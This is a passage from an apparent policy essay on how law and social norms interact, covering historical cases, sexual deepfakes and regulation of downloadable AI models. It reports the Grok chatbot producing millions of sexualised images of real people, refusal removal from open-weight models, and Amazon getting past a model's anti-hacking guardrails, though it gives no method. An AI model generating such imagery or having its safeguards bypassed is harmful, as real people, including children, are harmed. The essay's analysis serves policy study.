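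Almost 200 new stations went on the air by February 1927, using whatever frequencies they liked, and some existing stations changed frequency or raised their power. Where signals overlapped, listeners heard two programmes at once or a loud whistle. Many stations stayed on the frequencies Hoover had assigned them, so the Supreme Court was exaggerating when it wrote in 1943 that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." But one station that moved could spoil reception for all of another station's listeners, so it wasn't enough for most broadcasters to behave well.

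Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission. The commission could grant a licence only if the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Applicants had to give up any claim to own their frequency.

In the months without control, newcomers gained, as did stations like Zenith's that were willing to take a better frequency. These gains hurt listeners and the stations that kept their old frequencies. Under the new law, large commercial stations gained most. In 1928 the commission reserved 40 of the 90 available channels for powerful stations that would each have a channel to themselves at night, and several hundred other stations had to share the rest. The number of college stations fell by about half between 1927 and 1930, partly because many could not afford the required equipment or the lawyers to defend their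 licences.

The economist Thomas Hazlett argued in 1990 that the interference had not made this kind of regulation necessary. Before July 1926, broadcasters had generally accepted that a frequency belonged to whoever used it first, and Hoover's department had enforced that understanding. After he withdrew, the courts began to take over. In November 1926 an Illinois judge ordered a newcomer to stop interfering with WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, because WGN had used the frequency first. In Hazlett's view, Congress stepped in before such property rights could become established, giving politicians control over licences and protecting the large broadcasters from competitors.

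The timing supports him, because in December 1926, only weeks after the Illinois ruling, Congress passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to renounce any property right in their frequencies. But a temporary order from one county court is weak evidence that judges could have managed the whole spectrum, especially since radio signals cross state lines at night. Nobody can know how well the courts would have done, because Congress didn't give them time.

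Whoever is right, culture did not replace law in this case. Hazlett's alternative to the commission was property rights enforced by judges, which is also law. The norm of leaving other stations' frequencies alone worked while broadcasters believed that Hoover could punish them, and it began to fail within months of their learning that he couldn't.

### Swiss voters and the one-franc fine

A law with almost no penalty can still affect behaviour. In 1951 five of the 26 Swiss cantons fined citizens who did not vote, usually one franc, then less than a dollar. Four later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine, and only Schaffhausen kept them. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004) compared turnout across all the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, allowing for the general decline in Swiss turnout and for lasting differences between cantons.

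On average, abolishing the duty to vote reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on whether large cantons were given more weight. So many people are unlikely to have been voting just to avoid a one-franc fine. Funk tested this by looking at the introduction of postal voting, which let people mail their ballots instead of going to a polling station. If small burdens mattered so much, turnout should have risen noticeably, but she found no significant increase. She concluded that the law had mattered mostly because it declared voting to be a duty.

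The comparison with postal voting is less conclusive than it looks. Voting by post saves effort, but it also removes the social pressure of neighbours seeing who turns up at the polling station. These two effects on turnout could have cancelled each other out.

The four cantons also reacted very differently:

| Canton | Estimated fall in turnout, in percentage points | Estimate after allowing for the canton's own trend |
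|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 16.5 to 18.4 | 14.3 to 14.6 |
| St Gallen | 7.4 to 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Thurgau | 4.7 to 7.9 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Zurich | 0.7 to 1.5 | a rise of 5.2 to 5.7 |

Only Aargau's result is clear under both methods. In St Gallen, turnout had dropped sharply before the law changed, so the government may have abolished a duty people had already stopped taking seriously. Funk notes that allowing for each canton's trend leaves very little variation to study, which could hide a real effect. With only four changes in the law, she thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions.

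Aargau also had the strongest habit of voting. About 80% of its citizens voted before the abolition, compared with 40 to 50% in the other three cantons, where there was less of a norm left to lose. Even Aargau's strong norm seems to have depended partly on the law.

The duty to vote did have some enforcement. The yearly bill reminded people that they had failed to vote, and in some small districts an official came to the door to collect the franc. Aargau is therefore evidence about the effect of a law with a tiny penalty and reliable detection, and weaker evidence about a law that nobody enforces.

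### When a fine increases the offence

Zurich had raised its fine for not voting from one franc to ten while voting was still compulsory. Funk suspects that some citizens then felt they could pay for the right to stay at home, though she has too little data to test this. Two other economists had found a similar reaction among parents in Haifa, Israel.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

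| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and did not come back down after it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but say they cannot tell from their data which is correct.

One explanation is that parents learned from the fine how a centre would punish lateness. The contract did not cover lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child if they were often late. They could infer from the fine that nothing worse than a small charge would happen, and they still knew this after the centre removed the fine.

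The other explanation is that the norm changed. Parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse, but the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This accounts well for the initial increase. To explain why parents did not return to their old habits, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, that once people see something as a commodity, they keep seeing it that way.

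Gneezy and Rustichini's follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), recorded how late each family was. It again found more late arrivals in the six centres with a fine, and a further increase after the centres removed it. The increase was greatest among families that had often been late beforehand, so the fine mainly encouraged lateness among people who already felt less bound by the norm.

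Others have not reproduced the effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) surveyed people recruited online about how they would behave in similar situations. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, but only while the fines were in place, and there was very little sign that they had weakened social motives. But the respondents had no real child to collect or teacher waiting, and people may not foresee that a fine will make them feel less guilty. The day-care studies observed what parents did, though each covered only ten centres and one type of business.

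The result differed from New York's partly because the penalty was of a different kind. Parents could pay 10 shekels as often as they liked, but a diplomat whose car had lost its plates could not pay a little more to keep parking illegally. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. A penalty is most likely to backfire when it is small, certain and repeatable. For a large AI company, a fine much smaller than the profit from a careless release would be such a penalty.

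### Laws that nobody reports

Police and regulators see only a small part of what people do, so enforcing most laws depends on someone reporting the offence. According to figures for 2014 from an association of fraud examiners, tips uncovered 42.2% of workplace frauds, while law enforcement agencies detected only 2.2% themselves. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) mathematically models the consequences of this dependence on reporting.

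In the model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as evading tax, and is then paired at random with a partner, for instance in business. Each suffers from the partner's bad behaviour and finds it awkward to work with someone with different standards. The law sets a limit on the behaviour. People who respect the limit have good reasons to report a partner who exceeds it, but those who exceed it themselves keep quiet because an investigation could expose them too.

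Let η be the chance that the authorities catch an offender without help, and s the share of people who obey the law. An offender escapes only if the authorities notice nothing and the partner is also an offender. The chance of being caught is therefore

η + (1−η)s

Suppose that breaking the law gains everyone 50, that the fine is 100, that the authorities catch 5% of offenders on their own, and that people who obey the law report partners who break it. If 60% of people obey, the chance of being caught is 62%, so the expected fine is 62, which is more than the gain. If only 40% obey, the expected fine falls to 43, which is less than the gain. The tipping point is about 47%. Above it, obedience spreads because potential offenders expect their partners to report them. Law-breaking spreads below it, because each new offender leaves one person fewer to report the others. The same law and penalty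 can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what people expect of one another.

A sudden ban on something most people do starts below the tipping point. A limit that catches only the worst offenders leaves nearly everyone else free to report them. Once behaviour has improved, the government can tighten the limit. In a summary of their work, Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of smoking bans, which began in places such as restaurants and cinemas, moved on to offices, and changed social norms along the way. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because people were also learning more about the dangers of smoke then.

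An unpopular law can also weaken other laws. If strict rules on minor drug offences make criminals of a large part of a neighbourhood, those people become reluctant to talk to the police about theft or gangs. Acemoglu and Jackson add that reporting works badly where offenders mostly deal with one another, as smugglers do. Criminal hackers who trade on private forums are in much the same position, and a person who uses a downloaded model alone has no partner to report them.

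The model leaves out retaliation against people who report lawbreakers, and retaliation would make the problem worse. Its more hopeful result is that everyone obeys if the fine is high enough, even when the authorities detect nothing by themselves, because some people always respect the law and will report those who don't.

### What people learn from a law

In the day-care centres, the fine may have revealed how little the managers could do about lateness. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, examine this kind of effect in general. In their model, a person has three motives for doing the right thing: concern for others, the incentives set by law, and the wish for a good reputation. In simplified form, the person acts well when

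v × e + y + R > c

Here v is how much the person cares about others, e is how much the act benefits others, y is the reward for acting well or the penalty avoided, R is the gain in reputation, and c is the cost. A tougher law raises y, but people may also infer something about e or R from the law, because governments often know things that citizens do not.

If people conclude from a heavy penalty that the harm is worse than they had thought, the law works better than the penalty alone would suggest. If they conclude that the government needs heavy penalties because misconduct is common, it looks more normal and carries less stigma. A government should therefore set tougher penalties than it otherwise would if it wants to emphasise how harmful an act is, and milder ones if it wants people to know how decent their neighbours are. Bénabou and Tirole find that such signalling is worthwhile only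 when penalties are costly to use, as prison is. If penalties cost society nothing, the government can set them high enough to get the behaviour it wants.

Experiments they review give some support to both parts of this claim. In one, participants could contribute to a common fund or let others pay. A penalty too small to deter a selfish person had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the participants had voted for it, largely because the vote led them to expect more cooperation from one another. In another, someone who had watched an earlier round could impose a substantial penalty for low effort. Players who had worked hard took the penalty as a sign that their partner had not, and then worked less themselves.

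This could explain the Swiss results. A one-franc fine added almost nothing to y, but the duty behind it may have persuaded people that their neighbours considered voting important. When a canton abolished the duty, citizens could reasonably conclude that fewer people thought so. But Funk's figures can't show whether citizens reasoned this way.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is a law with very little enforcement. States began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and requires them to impose the same ban within their territory. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states, including Russia, have a veto.

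The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who moved to the United States that year, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, nobody could prove otherwise, so they, like the offenders in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, expected others to break the law.

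Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention mattered even though the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. The ban made such work shameful even where it did not prevent it. It also made secret work harder, because a government that has to conceal a programme cannot recruit openly or let its researchers publish, and any of them may reveal it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, revealed the Soviet programme after he defected to Britain in 1989.

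Trager admits that nobody can be certain what states would have built without the convention. According to the same article, some powerful countries thought biological weapons less effective than others they already had, so they gave up little by accepting the ban, and monitoring seemed less necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspections, because armies expected chemical weapons to be more useful in battle. States may therefore have avoided open work on biological weapons partly because they saw little point in it.

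I think the Soviet deception is still better evidence for Trager's view than against it. Governments usually keep their weapons secret, but one that saw no stigma in the work would not have needed to disguise laboratories as civilian institutes or invent a story about meat. But the stigma mattered only to people who cared about their standing with the rest of the world. It did not deter the Aum Shinrikyo cult, although Japan had joined the convention in 1982.

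The convention may also be a poor precedent for restraining AI systems that can hack, because intelligence agencies find hacking very useful. Trager thinks arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the power of the strongest states. Armies also expect autonomous weapons to be useful, and after eight years of UN talks on them, governments could barely agree in December 2021 to hold ten more days of discussion.

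### When law and norms replace, support or undermine each other

Law can make up for a missing norm if the state can identify offenders and take away something they need, as New York did without having to persuade any diplomat that blocking a loading zone was wrong. A norm can replace law if nearly everyone holds it and society can tolerate the exceptions. The few unpaid tickets of the best-behaved missions were tolerable, but radio stations that moved were not, because each one could ruin reception for thousands of listeners.

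Law and norms support each other when most people already comply and can see what others do. The law then gives people someone to report offenders to, and their reports save the state much of the work of detecting them. Even a token penalty may help if people take it as a sign of what their neighbours expect, particularly if they chose the penalty themselves. But this support can be fragile, and if Aargau is typical, it may be a mistake to repeal a law because everyone already obeys it.

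A law is likely to weaken a norm if its penalty is so small that people treat it as a price, or if it forbids something that most people do and see nothing wrong with. The second kind of law can also make better laws harder to enforce.

This matters for rules on open-weight models. Hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to attack a hospital, so social norms support a law against it, and the main difficulty is finding the attacker. People disagree much more about removing a model's refusals, which many hobbyists and researchers do for harmless reasons. If a government suddenly made it a crime to possess a model with its refusals removed, many otherwise law-abiding people would become offenders. Some of them are among the people most likely to notice when someone in their online community is planning an attack, and they would then have a reason not to call the police.

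## What do sexual deepfakes show about norms and law for AI?

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Many ordinary people, including schoolchildren, have made one. People have tried nearly every kind of restraint: public disapproval, company rules, pressure from payment firms, criminal law and, since 2 December 2026, an EU ban on the tools. Most adults condemn sexual deepfakes, but a few per cent say they have made, shared or threatened to share them. Some companies have reduced the number of images on their own services, but nobody has yet measured a fall in the total as a result of a law.

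### Why one image needs no skill

People faked nude pictures in darkrooms and later in Photoshop, but a convincing fake took practice. The first AI tools, which put one person's face on another's body, still required considerable technical skill, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan. Diffusion models, which can make a picture from a written description or alter an existing photograph, removed that requirement. Users of open-weight diffusion models can also add a small file, trained on pictures of one person, that makes the model reproduce their likeness. In 2025 Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models targeted women.

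People don't need to run a model themselves to get an image, though. On a "nudifier" website, a customer uploads an ordinary photograph of someone and gets back a version without clothes. Only the people who build the site need any technical skill. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that studies children's use of media, notes that the process takes minutes. The business is also profitable, and Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that it was worth up to $36 million a year.

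So people need almost no skill to make a sexual deepfake, which is the separation of ability from skill that Schneier describes. The targets also have very little defence. A company can fix the software that a hacker would exploit, but a student can't do anything about a photograph her classmates already have.

### How many people do it, and how many condemn it

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered sexual deepfakes harmful, although many had barely heard of them. Of all respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to some form of perpetration.

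In a newer survey of over 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake (Hedrih 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). This does not establish an increase, because the two surveys covered different countries. Both also depend on what people will admit. Since 3.2% of the newer sample is only about 230 people, a few careless or joking answers can noticeably change the result.

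If the figure is roughly right, about 97% of adults have followed the norm. In a country with 55 million adults, about as many as Britain has, the other 3.2% would still be nearly 1.8 million people.

The practice may be more common among teenagers. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI images, and nearly one in five had made them or knew someone who had. Almost two-thirds of that last group said the images involved people they knew personally. One student who shows an image to a whole class can account for many teenagers who "knew someone", so the share who made one themselves must be lower, perhaps much lower.

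People are also more tolerant of viewing the images than of making them. In the survey Hedrih describes, 18% had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. MedBound Times' *Respondents Find Seeking Sexually Explicit Deepfakes More Acceptable Than Creating or Sharing* reports the same difference in tolerance in another survey. For *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) asked 7,231 people to judge hypothetical cases. Respondents' judgments varied with who the target was and how someone used the image.

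In a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, about a quarter either accepted or felt neutral about making, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent (Jacques 2025, *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes*). The norm against them is therefore widespread but not universal, and it is weakest for viewers, who create the demand.

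### Why disapproval did not prevent use

Diamond dealers keep their promises because others would find out if they didn't, but someone who makes a sexual deepfake can keep it private, and the person in it may never know. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, gives victims' lack of awareness as one reason its figures may be too low. Nearly a quarter of respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. Threats were the most common form and altered images the least common, but victims are more likely to know about a threat than about an altered image that someone keeps private.

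Anonymity protects even people with a lot to lose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read a random sample of 1,000 posts that started threads on 4chan's board for adult requests. They classified 86% as requests for someone to make sexual images of a real person. The posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. These men could have lost a relationship or a job if they were exposed, but hardly anyone could connect a post with its author.

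The forum also has norms of its own, and they favour the misuse. Other users make the pictures and post them, often without payment.

Conscience may also be a weak restraint. Hedrih's title indicates that perpetrators often think of what they did as a joke, and people who don't think they hurt anyone have little guilt to fear. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, believes people should shun those who use nudifiers, but thinks social disapproval has not yet caught up with the technology. If he is right, fewer people will make sexual deepfakes as the norm strengthens. The surveys so far cannot test this, because they asked different people different questions.

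### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

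Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| Who counted | What they examined | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | At least 41% sexualised women | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% sexualised men, women or children | Over 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |
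| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, published on 5 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | None given |

The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) classified images by clothing, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also included sexual poses and the appearance of sexual fluids. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample.

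Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the center did not look at users' requests, so its figure of three million includes pictures of people who do not exist. It is therefore not a count of victims. Many of the images showed swimwear rather than nudity. They still far outnumbered the videos on MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, which had 43,000 at its peak in 2023, although those videos were more explicit.

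X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later it said its Grok account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards. People could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had already linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The measured fall covers only what Grok posted on X, because nobody outside the company could count what users made elsewhere.

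The episode is weak evidence that companies will restrain themselves. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, and that several countries banned Grok. X acted only after millions of images had appeared, and its owner had helped popularise the feature.

But Grok's case also shows that a developer keeps control over a closed model. Within a day, X could change what millions of people were able to do, and it could also identify users. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report on Techdirt that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X had reported them. People depicted in the images have also sued xAI.

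### App stores, search engines and advertising

Nudifiers depend on other companies to find customers. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudifier apps from their stores after press coverage, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). In a November 2025 report, the Dutch organisation Offlimits found no apps specifically for making nude images in either store, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully.

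Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, from about the same time, however, says that nudifying tools often have apps in both stores. Both findings could be true if the providers advertise their apps as general photo editors. Even a completely effective app-store ban would have left the websites open, and Offlimits found those with a single Google search. Google had promised in 2024 to remove such links or rank them lower, but The Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women's issues, reports that Google failed to do so.

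According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, Meta blocks searches for words such as "nudify" and has sued one provider for advertising on its platforms. But Indicator, counting from 10 September 2025, found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifying tools on Facebook and Instagram, and more than 25,000 over the year. Six of the ten leading nudifying sites let customers log in with a Google account. Meta and Google both had rules against nudifiers while other parts of their businesses served them.

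### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, including models of particular people. In spring 2025, payment firms pressured it over sexual content. It tightened its rules in April, lost card payments in May and let customers pay with cryptocurrency instead. It also banned models of real people that month.

After Civitai banned the models, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported in July 2025. Hugging Face's rules prohibit non-consensual sexual images, but AI Forensics later found that only 3% of the small web apps it audited there moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. Civitai's ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer images.

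Pressure on banks worked well against spam because the sellers needed to take card payments. It wouldn't affect the many people who make sexual deepfakes without selling anything, such as the volunteers on 4chan or someone running a free model at home.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes itself began as a replacement for Reddit's main deepfake forum, opening about a week after Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. It closed in early May 2025, when its operators said an important service provider had permanently withdrawn. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes. It is unknown whether the bill prompted the provider to leave.

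Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the two events to look for displacement. They counted weekly posts on 4chan and on two large pornographic sites, which they call A and B, from November 2024 to September 2025. To predict a deepfake section's activity without the events, they combined other sections of the same site, such as those for professional pornography, so that the mixture matched the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. They then compared the prediction with the actual counts.

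Site A's deepfake section received an average of 737 more posts a week than predicted, and 111 more new or returning contributors. Site B's section for AI-generated images received 103 more posts and 11 more contributors, while its sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. 4chan's board for adult requests received about 3,294 more posts.

This is good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the rise. Activity on site A began to exceed the prediction in March, before the vote. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. Its result was also the most extreme of only ten in the comparison, which could happen by chance one time in ten. Some of site B's AI-generated images may show invented people. The comparison sections also can't account for improvements in AI image tools during 2025, which could have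 increased posting without any new law.

Former MrDeepFakes users are unlikely to explain the whole increase. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts on that site, an average of fewer than 200 a week over its life, while Site A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepFakes had become much busier by the end, some of the increase must have come from new demand.

The study also ends eight months before the new law required platforms to remove images, so it tests how people responded to a closure and to the prospect of enforcement, but not to enforcement itself.

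### Whom the laws bind

A law can target the person who makes or shares an image, the company that provides the tool, or the website that hosts the result. Governments have made different choices.

| Law | Maker or sharer | Tool provider | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Crime to publish or threaten to publish, since May 2025 | No specific duty | Must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 |
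| South Korea's 2024 changes | Crime to make, share, possess or watch | Not the focus | Not the focus |
| British laws | In England and Wales, a crime to share (since 2024) and to make or request (since 2026) | Ban planned | Must act against illegal images and remove them within 48 hours |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Mostly left to national criminal law | Banned since 2 December 2026, unless the system has adequate safeguards | Other EU rules apply, without a fixed deadline |

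Umbach and colleagues found that people in countries with laws specifically against sexual deepfakes still reported committing the offence, and concluded that the laws were inadequate to deter it. But a law can reduce an offence without ending it, and the survey could not show how common sexual deepfakes would have been without these laws.

### Enforcement in the United States

The day after the removal duty took effect, Newsroom America reported that the Federal Trade Commission had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), the commission explains that victims can complain to it if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. In June the Justice Department seized domains used to publish fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

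The deadline helps most on platforms that obey American law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that site A honours removal requests, and records link its servers and domains to Belize. On 4chan, most posts disappear within days, often before a victim could find them and get a response to a removal request. By then other users may have saved the pictures.

Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick, a critic of the company, thinks the law is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

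Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison for the platform duties. A count of removed images would not be enough to show whether the duties work, because it could rise if platforms worked faster, victims complained more or people posted more images.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea changed its law in 2024 after a scandal over sexual deepfakes in Telegram chat groups. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, cites a report in *Der Spiegel* that people had made deepfakes of women and girls at more than 500 schools and universities. That September, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or knowingly watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing them to seven years, and removed the requirement for prosecutors to prove that the maker intended to share them.

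This law applies to viewers, who are judged leniently under the social norm. Police nevertheless recorded 1,202 cases in 2024, up from 180 in 2023, and more than 1,500 in the year to October 2025. The increase doesn't show whether the law worked, because after a national scandal more victims come forward and police look harder. About four in five of the suspects police caught in 2024 were teenagers, who may know little about sentencing.

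In England and Wales, the criminal law covers sharing, making and requesting an image, so a person can commit an offence without publishing anything. The American federal law has a gap here, but even in England and Wales police still have to learn that a private image exists. Platforms have separate duties, and in September 2026 the regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom had also fined 4chan, which is contesting the regulator's authority over it, for not complying with Britain's online safety law. The government plans to ban nudification tools and, as Digital Watch reports, to issue guidance on blocking access to sites that refuse to comply. These measures are too recent for anyone to have assessed their effect.

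### The first days of the EU ban

The EU ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Providers may not put such a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A general image generator can therefore remain legal if it reliably refuses requests for such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

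Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban took effect (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. They also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the figure in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

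The test picture did not show a real person, so these results did not break the consent rule. But the sites' main safeguard was to have users tick a box or dismiss a warning about consent, which a dishonest user can easily do. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a lawful way to test the sites with pictures donated by volunteers.

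The ban has been in force for one day, which is too little time to judge it. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop nudifiers from spreading. Its draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Earlier cases suggest that the Commission could close some sites, at least to users in Europe. Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025) reports that three nudifier sites with a combined 100,000 Australian visits a month withdrew from Australia in November 2025 after an official warning. But some of their users may have moved to other sites or disguised their location, and nobody reported how many stopped using such sites.

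Search results can also outlast the sites they list. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such content. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that were no longer active, for instance because the authorities had seized them. Another 22 were named on pages that linked directly to a nudifier. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover these gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

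Regulators will find the open-weight models harder to control than the websites. At least two of the nudifier sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If regulators close those sites, other people can build new ones on the same model, and users with suitable hardware can run it themselves.

Web traffic alone will therefore not show whether the ban works. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, which gives regulators a baseline. If that number halves, fewer people may be making images, or more may be using smaller sites or running models at home, which produces no site visits. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask comparable groups of people the same questions every year, including how often they had made or found such images and which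 tools they had used.

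## Can law still work once models can be downloaded?

Regulators can close a nudifier website, but they cannot find every copy of the model behind it, and anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its guardrails. The law can still help in other ways, such as by regulating developers before they release a model or improving the security of people an attacker might target.

| Where law acts | What it can require | Who is answerable | What survives once copies are private |
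|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | Safety tests, secure storage of weights, permission to publish | A few large developers | Nothing for that model, except liability for having released it |
| Hosting and distribution | Removal of files, checks on customers, records of use | Model libraries and cloud companies | Control over people who rent computing, but not over those with their own hardware |
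| The user's conduct | No hacking, fraud or poisoning | The offender, if police can identify them | The whole law, but without a developer's records as evidence |
| Materials for an attack | Screening of orders, licences for dangerous substances | Suppliers and laboratories | The whole law |
| Security of targets | Prompt repairs, backups, secure products | Software makers, hospitals, utilities | The whole law |

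Downloading weakens controls on release and hosting far more than it weakens laws on poisons or hospital security. Yet the American government's boldest step in 2026 was to restrict access to two closed models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, but had extra guardrails against hacking requests. Amazon found a way around those guardrails and warned the government, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

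On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreigners living in the United States, even Anthropic employees. The company risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

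The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from using them. *Alert*, a trade-press article (Sivesind, 2026), describes the letter more broadly, as an order to disable both models for every user.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers the legal reasoning new. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014, his department had advised that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

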